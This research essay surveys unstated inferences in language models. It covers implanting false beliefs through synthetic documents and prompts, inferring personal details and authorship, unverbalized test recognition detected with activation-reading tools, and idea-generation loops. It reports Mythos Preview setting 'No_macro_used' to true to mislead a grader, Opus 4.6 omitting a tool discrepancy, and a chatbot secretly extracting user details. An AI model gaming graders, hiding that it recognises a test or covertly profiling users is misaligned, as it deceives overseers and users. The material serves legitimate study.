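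The researchers compared three methods of knowledge editing, or changing what a model knows. The simplest was prompting. Claude wrote 20 versions of a prompt, and the researchers kept the most convincing. The second was direct editing, which involves finding the weights that link cake baking to 350°F and altering them to give 450°F. The most laborious was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true, then about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these as though they were ordinary training text. The documents were about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total, and cost about $80 per fact to generate.

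The tests of wider use avoided asking for the temperature:

- **Tasks.** The model wrote code for a smart oven or made a web page with a sample recipe.
- **Consequences.** It answered a question about heat-related safety in commercial bakeries.
- **Estimates.** It estimated what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run. Slocum and colleagues use this example to show a quantity several steps removed from the original claim.

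Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the 24 false facts in all these tests, while direct editing mostly failed. An edited model might repeat one altered sentence without changing anything that followed from it. But the prompted model's apparent belief was shallow. It often dropped the claim when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue with it. The model trained on documents usually kept the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

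How plausible a claim was made a large difference.

| Kind of claim | Example | After document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Answers followed the claim, but the original model already found many such claims plausible |
| Earlier event, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Answers followed the claim and mostly survived a challenge |
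| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Answers followed the claim and mostly survived a challenge |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Answers followed the claim less often, and the model gave it up more easily |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a passage containing the law and asked what was wrong, it could pick out the error. So the wording of a question can determine both whether a model produces a claim and whether it accepts it.

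A second model judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers skipped answers that did not clearly fit either. A maintenance budget that did not address oven temperature, for example, would not be counted. The high scores therefore mean that answers that took a side usually took the false one, but they do not measure how often the fact came up.

It is also unclear how many of the consequences the model worked out for itself, because the account of the false world included possible implications of the claim, and some of the 40,000 documents may have mentioned worn-out ovens or burns. When trained on documents that merely paraphrased the account, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Slocum and colleagues infer that varied documents force the model to fit a fact into the rest of its knowledge. But varied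 documents might instead help because they state more of the consequences. Testing this would require choosing a consequence, removing every document that states it, and training the model again.

In one check, the researchers put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the model could easily recognise such a document as untrustworthy. Yet after training, it accepted all but the most obvious falsehoods about as readily as it did without the notice. Either it did not make the judgment during training, or the judgment had no effect on what it learned. The researchers prevented the learning entirely only by training the model on conversations that told it to pretend the claim was true.

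### Mentioning the fact when nobody asks

Training on the documents alone had the side effect of making the model mention the implanted subject in answers where the original model would not have. For most of their experiments, Slocum and colleagues therefore added an equal number of ordinary web pages to the training data and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. They masked the tag, so the model could read it but was not trained to produce it. The model could then learn to expect the implanted subject only after the tag.

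They measured the side effect in detail for several facts, including a false account of how the US drug regulator approved Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. They used three kinds of question, each further from the subject than the last. A closely related question was how the regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. A more distant one was what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, and one answer gave Relyvrio as an example of why policy needs nuance. The last kind was unrelated to the fact but contained words that might prompt the model to mention it. In one of these, a novelist wanted to make committee votes emotionally moving, and the model wrote a scene in which a doctor whose sister had died of ALS reviewed the Relyvrio results.

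With documents alone, the model brought up the implanted subject much more often than the original model did. Adding web pages reduced the mentions and adding the masked tag reduced them further, especially in answers to the more distant questions. Some excess remained even then. The researchers also tried other remedies:

| Change to the training | Unprompted mentions | Belief in the fact |
|---|---|---|
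| Ordinary web pages and a masked tag | Much lower | Mostly unchanged |
| The masked tag without web pages | Higher than with both | Not the main effect |
| Web pages and a tag that the model also learns to produce | Not the main effect | Lower, especially in questions about consequences |
| 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 | Much lower | Lower |
| A penalty for departing from the original model on web pages | Lower, but less so than with the tag | Slightly lower |

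A mention counted whether the model gave the true or the false version, so these results measure how readily a subject comes up, not what the model believes about it. In another test, the researchers told the models that they had recently been fine-tuned on some false information and asked them to identify it. Models trained on the documents alone sometimes named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when the question called the information true. This also suggests that the subject came up readily and that the models had no special awareness of having learned a falsehood. The masked tag almost eliminated these answers, but models often stated the fact when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, probably because the synthetic documents contained so many words expressing surprise.

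The bias is also visible inside the network. The researchers ran a small model on 2,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after training, and averaged the difference in its activity. When they translated that difference into words, many of the words concerned the implanted fact, although the text did not. Adding more of the same difference made the model write passages resembling the synthetic documents. This shows only that a subject is active in the network, which is much less than showing that the model has drawn an unstated conclusion about it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested the same kind of bias and found that using fewer documents or adding unrelated text reduced it, but these changes also affected how far the model accepted the false fact. It may be hard to remove the bias completely without weakening the model's acceptance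 of the fact.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, found that a model that learns a new fact can then apply it in unrelated answers where it does not belong, which they call priming. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained a model on documents that discuss, but do not demonstrate, Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The model then did this more or less often, depending on the documents, without being asked about them. The researchers present this result as preliminary. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on liberal or conservative conversations also affected other tasks, though it had less effect the further a question was from politics.

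How often a model volunteers a fact therefore depends partly on how it was trained. A developer can make a model mention a fact much less often while the model still uses it, so a model's failure to mention a fact is poor evidence that it lacks the fact. Frequent mentions are also poor evidence of insight, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about one drug may bring it up only because those documents crowded out other examples.

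### False facts supplied in a prompt

Document training needs a separate run for each set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) made the most recent attempt to avoid this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, which also shows how researchers can train a model to use a fact without announcing it. They fine-tuned a single model, Qwen3-8B, on synthetic documents about many false facts, and put the fact each document assumed in a field before it. After training, they put a new false fact in that field and otherwise used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

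In one test, the field contained the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The researchers then asked roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. To answer consistently with the claim, the model had to combine it with its existing knowledge of the Himalayas. An answer counted towards the belief rate only if the model acted on the claim and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its chain of thought.

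On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Despite its low score, the original model did go along with some of the claims, but it nearly always added that the information came from the prompt. After training, the model often presented the claim as its own knowledge, invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated.

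The new method came close to separate document training on questions about consequences and on numerical estimates, except for events after the model's training text ended. In practical tasks, the model still cited the prompt much more often, and it backed down more easily when a user objected. But the new method kept most of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, which separate document training had damaged.

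Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model to recognise irrelevant facts and leave them out of its replies. They gave it ordinary requests with an unrelated fact in the field and used the original model's replies as the correct answers. In a further stage, they rewarded it for acting on a relevant fact without naming the source. They acknowledge that this could teach the model not to mention the prompt without changing how much it believes the fact.

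To check whether the trained models were privately rejecting the false claims, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a network's internal activity is pushing it towards. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when it dealt with a false claim. In the trained models, these words were about as rare as for true statements, even after the stage that rewarded silence about the source. This is some evidence that the models were not privately rejecting the claims, although the lens could miss doubts that a model represents without those words. The researchers used models with 7 to 27 billion weights and expect that more capable ones may be harder to convince. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that ordinary document training worked as well or better in larger models.

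### Stating a conclusion and using a fact

The city and cake experiments each include half of what Patel's question requires. No document identified City 50337, so the model had to infer which city it was, but the researchers asked for that directly. In the cake experiment, the model used a fact that nobody had asked about, but it had read that fact in thousands of documents. The food question comes closest to combining the two, because a model that answers it correctly uses the city's identity without having to state it. However, the question still names City 50337 and asks for something that depends on its location.

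A fuller test would train a model only on the distances and then ask it for short stories set in City 50337. If characters crossed the Seine much more often in these stories than in stories about the other code names, the model would have volunteered an inference that no document contained. A mention of the Seine would be easier to interpret than one of Relyvrio, since a model that merely tended to repeat its training documents would fill the stories with distances.

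Both experiments also relied on heavy repetition. The model had 5,045 clues to each city's location, and the false facts typically took hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Swanson's case for fish oil rested on only 59 articles, and seeing the connection made none of them easier to predict.

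## What models infer about a writer or a test and say only when asked

Someone who complains online about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on their commute probably lives in Melbourne, which is known for these turns. GPT-4 made this inference in 2023 when researchers asked it to guess the writer's location. The prompt mentioned the hook turn, so the model only had to recall the link to Melbourne. That makes the task easier than the two-step questions that models often fail, where they have to recall both facts. If a model replies to such a person without mentioning Melbourne, it is probably not because it couldn't make the inference.

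### Personal details from Reddit comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) invented the Melbourne comment for *Beyond Memorization* to avoid exposing a real person, but their main experiment used real comments. They took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016 and labelled eight personal attributes by hand. They dropped the labels they were unsure of, which left 1,066. They gave each person's comments to nine language models and asked for up to three guesses per attribute.

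GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label in 85.5 percent of cases, and one of its three guesses did in 95.2 percent.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess matched the label |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

These figures measure how well the models agreed with the researchers, not with what the Reddit users would have said about themselves. A model and a researcher who share a stereotype can agree and both be wrong. But the researchers could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web in hard cases, while the models had only the comments.

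Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which removed places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 percent, so it could still infer more than half of the locations from slang and other indirect clues. Across the attributes the tool covers, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 43.9 percent on the labels the researchers had found easiest, but only from 69.2 to 61.5 percent on the hardest. The hardest group held at most 20 labels, so its drop may come from a single answer.

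The request named every attribute, so these results show what a model infers when asked. The main experiment did not test whether a model would mention someone's city while answering another question.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 played a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out the user's age, sex and place of residence. In each round it wrote a private note of what it had inferred, then a public reply. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2 percent of the time. Its notes, which could be read without looking inside the network, contained conclusions that its replies left out. This counts as withholding because the chatbot had instructions to keep its purpose hidden.

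### Naming the author of an unpublished text

Models can sometimes go further and name the writer. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper described pasting in 125 words from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series and asking who had written them. Claude Opus 4.7 named her, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Piper had turned off the chatbot's memory, and she got the same result on a friend's computer and through the interface that programmers use.

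Claude also identified Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review, a fantasy novel (from about 500 words) and a college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. Its explanations were often nonsense. For instance, it said that members of the effective altruism movement, which she writes about, famously love the film she had reviewed. Piper thinks the models detect small habits of style and make up the reasoning afterwards. If so, a model's written explanation is a poor record of how it identified the author.

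Other writers reported similar results. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel and from fewer words of a eulogy for her mother. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), Patrick Stevens, who calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet, found that Claude could reliably name him. Gwern Branwen collects such reports in his *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*.

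These are informal tests, and writers have less reason to publish the result when a model fails to recognise them. Piper did report that Claude could not name friends of hers who publish little under their own names, though it got close. Given one friend's messages from a group chat, it guessed two other members, one of whom was Piper, so it sometimes names her when someone else wrote the text. One of her readers suggested that Claude's training text might include her earlier rounds of this guessing game, which would make her a likely guess whenever anyone asks for an author.

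A controlled test would use the same prompt on unpublished texts by many people and count how often the model wrongly gave each name. It would also need to run without personal settings that could influence the guesses. Another reader at first got Yglesias and Alexander instead of Piper, then realised that most of Claude's guesses came from a list of favourite writers in his settings. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

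### Identifications that nobody asked for

Piper wrote that within a few exchanges of any substance, Claude "knows exactly who it's talking to", but her tests do not establish this because each prompt asked outright for the author's name. She also mentioned academics and researchers who reported that a model identified them from a draft or during a chat. She did not say whether they had asked, so some of those models may have volunteered the name.

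Stevens found that Claude denied knowing anything about him in one chat and named him in another. The denial was accurate and doesn't show Claude hiding what it knew, because he had asked in an empty chat with his name removed, which left Claude nothing to infer from. A more relevant result appears in the LessWrong version of his post, *claude knows who you are*. He adds there that Claude could identify him from his custom instructions, the standing preferences a user can attach to every chat, even after he had removed his location and the most telling items. A user who keeps such instructions may therefore be supplying enough to identify them in each conversation, whatever it is about.

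In a clearer case, a model acted on a guess about a user that nobody had asked it to make, and the guess was wrong. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In one conversation, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This idea appeared before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne.

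In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers then found the probable cause in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their replies had been left in the original language. Training on such examples would teach a model to look for signs of a hidden first language. The model never said "I think you are Russian", but its internal activity and its choice of language are good evidence that it had reached that conclusion.

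### Recognising a test

A model can also infer that a prompt comes from a test rather than a real user. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and want to measure it because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), leading models could sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use well above chance. But a correct answer does not show that the model recognised the test while taking it, because it may not have considered the question until asked.

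Counting spontaneous remarks avoids this problem but misses any recognition that the model leaves unstated. In a UK AI Security Institute comparison cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of test settings when asked after an interaction, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent. The rate at which the models mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Opus 4.6 might have recognised more tests and not mentioned them, or it might only have been better at working out the answer once asked.

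In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to say that it recognised a test, so the rate of spontaneous remarks has not simply declined with newer models. According to Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), that model often said it was being tested when given three extreme scenarios. The test consisted of many similar versions of those scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the test in versions where it said nothing.

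Developers now also look for recognition inside the network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, compared internal readings with the model's output turn by turn. The notes in *Evaluation Awareness* give the figures:

| Sign of recognition in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Internal readings unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal readings only | 6.5% |
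| Stated in the output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The internal readings clearly indicated recognition in 6.8 percent of turns, about six times the 1.1 percent in which the model stated it. This may mean that most recognition goes unstated, but the readings gave a clear signal in only about a quarter of the turns where the model did state it. They may also miss many cases of unstated recognition, or the two methods may be detecting partly different things.

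*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the most recent figures, from November 2026. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. An investigating system reads the model's internal activity, and another model assigns the score. A 6 is supposed to mean that the awareness influenced a concrete choice, so the 43 percent can't be compared with a count of silent recognition. cheema criticises Anthropic for unclear wording and for giving little idea of how the behaviour changed.

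### How a program describes internal activity in words

A linear probe of the kind used to look for stored facts scores one property that its makers chose in advance. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a method that lets researchers ask any question. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small trained add-on. Researchers run the original model on some text and copy its activity at one layer, as one vector per token. They insert those vectors into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary words and add a question such as "Does the model believe this is a test?" The oracle then writes an answer.

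Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four models on about a million examples each. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer training method that takes activity from every layer and devotes 37.5 percent of the training data to modelling the user.

An oracle can fail to mention something that the activity represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what the activity represents from what the oracle can put into words. An oracle can also answer vaguely. In a test described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

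The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which produced the descriptions of the supposed Russian speaker, work without a question. They consist of two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first receives a single vector of activity and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the first for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and the researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

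FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means the description is no more useful than knowing the average activity, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. The score does not measure whether the description is true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the pair on summaries of text and penalised large departures from that starting point.

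To check whether Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested, they generated descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. They found recognition in more than 5 percent of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated that it was being tested. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

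The measure counts a response if even one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so rare errors can inflate it. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, it would still flag about 5 percent of responses. Experiments that changed the conditions give stronger evidence. When the researchers made prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they rewrote, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise. When they pushed the model's activity towards or away from the idea of a test, the rate rose or fell as expected. They conclude that the tool can detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so, but warn that a rate of 20 percent does not mean the model believed it was in a test 20 percent of the time.

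### A check with a known answer

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create cases in which they knew whether the model had recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict whether the symbol would appear from the model's activity before that point. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen response with the symbol above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

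| Method | Best version's median score on four sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |

These scores come from the best of many versions, which makes the methods look better than they are, and all three methods were close to chance on one of the four sets. The base model without the oracle's extra training reached 0.580, so that training added little. On another set, the prompt's opening word almost perfectly predicted the symbol, so a method could do well there by using that word without detecting any belief about tests.

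The symbol is an imperfect label too. The model used it on 99.7 percent of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam but on only 2.6 percent of the harmful requests in one safety test. When told it was being tested, it used the symbol on 93.9 percent of those requests. It may have learned to mark anything that looks like an exam question, rather than every case where it believes it is being tested. If so, a method that correctly detects the belief would still score poorly when checked against the symbol.

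Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, so their results don't directly contradict Anthropic's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared groups of responses, and a tool can show that recognition is more common in one group than another even if it is unreliable for any single response. Current evidence supports the claim that models sometimes recognise tests without saying so, but it is not yet enough to say confidently that a particular model did so in a particular answer.

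### When the reading tool supplies the conclusion

The Melbourne comment shows why a verbal description of a model's activity can mislead. Suppose the activity represents only "hook turn", but the description mentions Melbourne. The program that wrote the description is also a language model, and it may have inferred Melbourne because drivers make hook turns there. The researchers would then be attributing that program's inference to the original model.

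Natural language autoencoders do make this kind of error. Given a model's activity on a text about Korean historical records, one produced a description that included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions are more reliable about themes than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. However, they could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model believed.

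A question increases the risk, because an oracle asked whether the writer lives in Melbourne can say yes just because the answer is plausible, as a model can at cue level 5. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded a question, their oracles' scores moved by as much as 10 percent, and one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names to explain an answer about electronic locks. The researchers give more weight to a description that mentions something unprompted. They also suspect that a tool which sees a single vector has less chance to make new inferences than a model that can reread the whole conversation. Such a tool could still infer Melbourne if the vector contained "hook turn".

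One control would be to read the activity of a model that doesn't know where drivers make hook turns. If the description still mentioned Melbourne, the tool must have supplied it. Another check is to change the supposed conclusion and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by giving Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The descriptions indicated that the model was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse instead of a rabbit, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". So the model had represented its rhyme before writing it, and the description had captured something that the model used.

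The same experiment on the Melbourne comment would change the city in the description and then ask the model for general commuting advice. If the advice then mentioned the new city's trains, the model must have been using an inference about where the writer lived. If the advice stayed the same, the model might have represented only that the writer waits for hook turns.

### Ordinary reasons for silence

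Even when a model has formed such a conclusion, it usually has little reason to state it. Someone who asks for a faster route to work already knows what city they live in. Remarking that a chemistry question looks like part of an exam doesn't improve the answer. Politeness is also a reason to stay silent, because many people would be disturbed if a chatbot told them their age and income without being asked, and insulted if it was wrong.

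Training to protect privacy can stop a model from answering even a direct question. Piper needed a longer prompt to get Claude to identify the author of a college application. Someone who gave up after the first refusal could not have told whether Claude was unable or unwilling to name the author. In 2023, though, such training was too weak to explain many of the cases in which models didn't state an inference. Staab and colleagues found that Meta's models refused none of their requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8 percent and Google's refused 10.7 percent. Many of Google's refusals may have been reactions to sensitive subjects such as domestic violence.

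In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic says it is "fine and good to flag" a suspected test, but asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it suspects one. A model that suspects a test, says nothing and behaves normally is therefore doing what its developer asked.

These explanations are plausible, but the studies did not measure how much each contributes. A researcher could test this by changing what the prompt permits without hinting at the conclusion. For example, the prompt could include the complaint about the intersection, a request for travel advice, and an invitation to add anything the model had noticed about the writer, relevant or not. If the model then mentioned Melbourne, it probably left the city out earlier because mentioning it seemed irrelevant or impolite.

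A claim of concealment requires evidence that the model acted to mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training exercise in which Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program that set "No_macro_used" to true. According to the descriptions of its activity, this was a way to mislead a grader, but the false line is suspicious even without them.

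Another case is less clear. Opus 4.6 had worked out that a sum came to 491, but a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, although it had instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

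## Asking models to find connections between distant subjects

A language model computes nothing between prompts, so something outside it has to start a search for distant connections. Swanson found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease by trial and error. A program can automate this trial and error by giving a model one pair of ideas after another and asking what connects them.

### Gwern's daydreaming loop

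Gwern's 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming* takes up Patel's question and describes a design for such a program. Gwern suggests two reasons why models with so much knowledge had produced so little that was new. The first is that their weights stay fixed after training, so they can't learn from their own thoughts. He compares the models to people who can't form new memories, and says he knows of no such person who made a major discovery.

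The other reason is that people go on thinking in the background. A retort or a solution comes to mind hours later, while they are doing something else or nothing at all. Gwern doesn't claim to know how this works. His guess is that the brain keeps pairing memories at random and brings the occasional interesting result to a person's attention. A program could imitate this as follows:

1. It picks two stored facts or passages at random from a database.
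2. It asks a model for a connection between them that is not obvious, such as a shared problem, an analogy or a contradiction.
3. It asks a second model, the critic, to score the answer from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. It adds the good answers to the database, where later rounds can combine them with something else.

The loop depends on connections being easier to judge than to invent, just as a pun is easier to laugh at than to think of. Gwern thinks it is enough to compare two facts at a time, because a stored connection can be paired with a third fact in a later round. The loop would miss a connection among three facts if no two of them looked interesting together, but he suspects such cases are too rare to matter.

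Most pairs lead nowhere, and Gwern calls the computing needed to try them the "daydreaming tax". His rough upper bound, based on the human brain, is 20 units of background search for each unit of ordinary work, though he adds that a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task as the model alone. If examining a pair takes as much computing as answering a question, then at 20 to 1 a service that answers a billion questions a day could examine 20 billion pairs a day, and all the pairs among a million facts in 25 days. A search of that size is possible, but the service's owner would pay about 20 times as much for computing.

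Gwern also shared Patel's premise that no language model had yet made a breakthrough. The premise is no longer true after the mathematical results of 2026. People chose the problems, but the results show that a model can make a breakthrough without daydreaming.

The request in step 2 names both ideas, which puts it at cue level 3, so the model derives whatever it finds on request and volunteers nothing. But the loop has one advantage over tests such as GIANTS: nobody picks the pair already knowing that it yields a connection. If the loop worked, the program and the model together would have found a connection that no person had pointed to. They would have to choose a pair worth examining, find a specific link between the two ideas, and recognise whether the link matters.

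### Choosing what to combine

The programmer Sean Goedecke, in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, describes a prototype he was already building when Gwern's essay appeared. He tried o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but had trouble getting facts to combine, because repeated requests for a concrete fact produced the same small set. He found no prompt that reliably drew out a random piece of knowledge. In the end he asked Claude Opus many times for twenty facts about a discipline he named, and pasted the answers into a file.

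So Goedecke had to supply the range of subjects himself. Gwern's version avoids this by drawing passages from a database, but it explores that database rather than the full contents of the model's weights.

Goedecke also filled prompts with snippets of poetry, prose and facts before asking for new ideas. He hoped the snippets would influence the models as half-formed thoughts influence a person, but the answers were much the same as without them. He suspects that training models as assistants teaches them to ignore anything that looks irrelevant, though he allows that a better prompt might have worked. The experiment came close to testing whether models volunteer connections, because the prompts contained material for a connection without asking for one.

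Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept returning to a narrow set of ideas even when they were given a full list to combine. In *Alien Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break 7,339 papers about language models into short statements, and grouped the recurring ones into 2,457 "idea atoms", which allow about 2.5 billion combinations of three. They gave each model the whole list 300 times, in a new order every time, and asked for novel but feasible combinations of three atoms.

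The researchers got more variety from two much smaller networks. One learned which atoms occur together in papers and gave each combination *S* a coherence score:

*C*(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ log *p*(atom | the atoms before it)

Here |*S*| is the number of atoms in the combination. The other network learned which atoms occur together in the work of a single author, and estimated how available a combination is to typical researchers:

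*A*(*S*) = average over researchers *r* of log *p*(*S* | *r*)

Artiles and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations from the first network and kept the 300 that best united high coherence with low availability. These are meant to be projects that make sense but that few researchers would think of. These 300 combinations covered the list more widely than the language models' choices did. On average, they shared 1.66 of their three atoms with the closest real paper, compared with 1.01 for random combinations. The language models' choices fell in between.

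The first network had learned from those same papers, which gives it an unfair advantage on that measure. On another measure, distance from existing work, the random combinations scored as the most novel, so novelty of that kind is easy to get and has little value. Artiles and colleagues showed that the language models choose from a narrow range, but they did not ask any researchers whether the projects were worth doing, so their results don't show that the wider range contains better ideas.

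### Random inspiration for people and models

Picking at random, as Gwern's loop does, avoids the narrowness. Designers use the same technique on themselves. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) compared its effect on people and language models in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*. They asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for ten products, such as a car, a sofa and a backpack. In one condition, each product came with a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus or a tornado. In the other, the starting point was an unmet user need.

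OpenAI's o3 rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same style, so that raters could not recognise a model by its prose. The researchers then recruited 1,002 other people to rate the ideas from 1 to 5. With random sources, the average originality of people's ideas rose from 2.57 to 2.93. The models' ideas were more original than people's in both conditions, but on average the sources did not improve them. Only the two highest-rated models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained, and only when the source was remote from the product. Their ratings rose by 0.12 points on the more distant half of the pairings and by 0.24 on the most distant tenth.

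Liu and colleagues suggest that people stay close to the product unless something pushes them away from it, whereas a model already ranges further and needs a stronger push. This is compatible with the narrow choices that Artiles and colleagues observed, because a model can have more original ideas than the average person and still have the same ones every time. The repetition is then hard to see in a single answer, which looks original, but shows up in a loop that asks thousands of times.

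People and models also took different things from the sources. When asked to design a car inspired by a pickle, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. People borrowed a cactus's thorns to deter backpack thieves, while models borrowed its way of collecting water from the air. The models carried over a mechanism, which is much closer to what Swanson did with the viscosity of blood.

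But the ideas that raters found most original were usually the ones they found least feasible, with a correlation of −0.74. One person, also inspired by a pickle, designed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. It scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. The modest gains from distant pairs are mildly encouraging for Gwern's loop, but they are gains in how surprising a product sounds to the public, and a scientific hypothesis also has to be true.

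### Finding a specific link

The models connected Goedecke's pairs of ideas too loosely. Given fungal threads and touch screens, a model might suggest a touch screen that uses the fungus's networked nature, with no workable explanation of what that would mean. The answers improved when he restricted the ideas to mechanisms and gave the program a particular problem to solve, because both changes put more hints in the question.

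Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CREATE to measure how well models find specific links. Each of its 931 questions names a starting point, usually a person, a gene or a chemical, and a kind of endpoint. One question asks for different ways to connect the French director Jean-Pierre Jeunet with someone nominated for the European Film Award for best animated feature. A good answer is that Yolande Moreau acted in Jeunet's film *Micmacs* and also voiced a character in *Mia and the Migoo*, a nominated film. A chain like this needs the same kind of recall as a two-step question, but the model has to choose the bridge entities itself.

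A chain scores zero if any link in it is false. Otherwise its quality, *f*, depends on its weakest link, and a link is weak if many others share it. Being someone's stepfather is a strong link, and coming from the same country is a weak one. The total score for a set of chains is

*s* = Σ γ^(*i*−1) · *f*(*u*ᵢ) · *d*ᵢ

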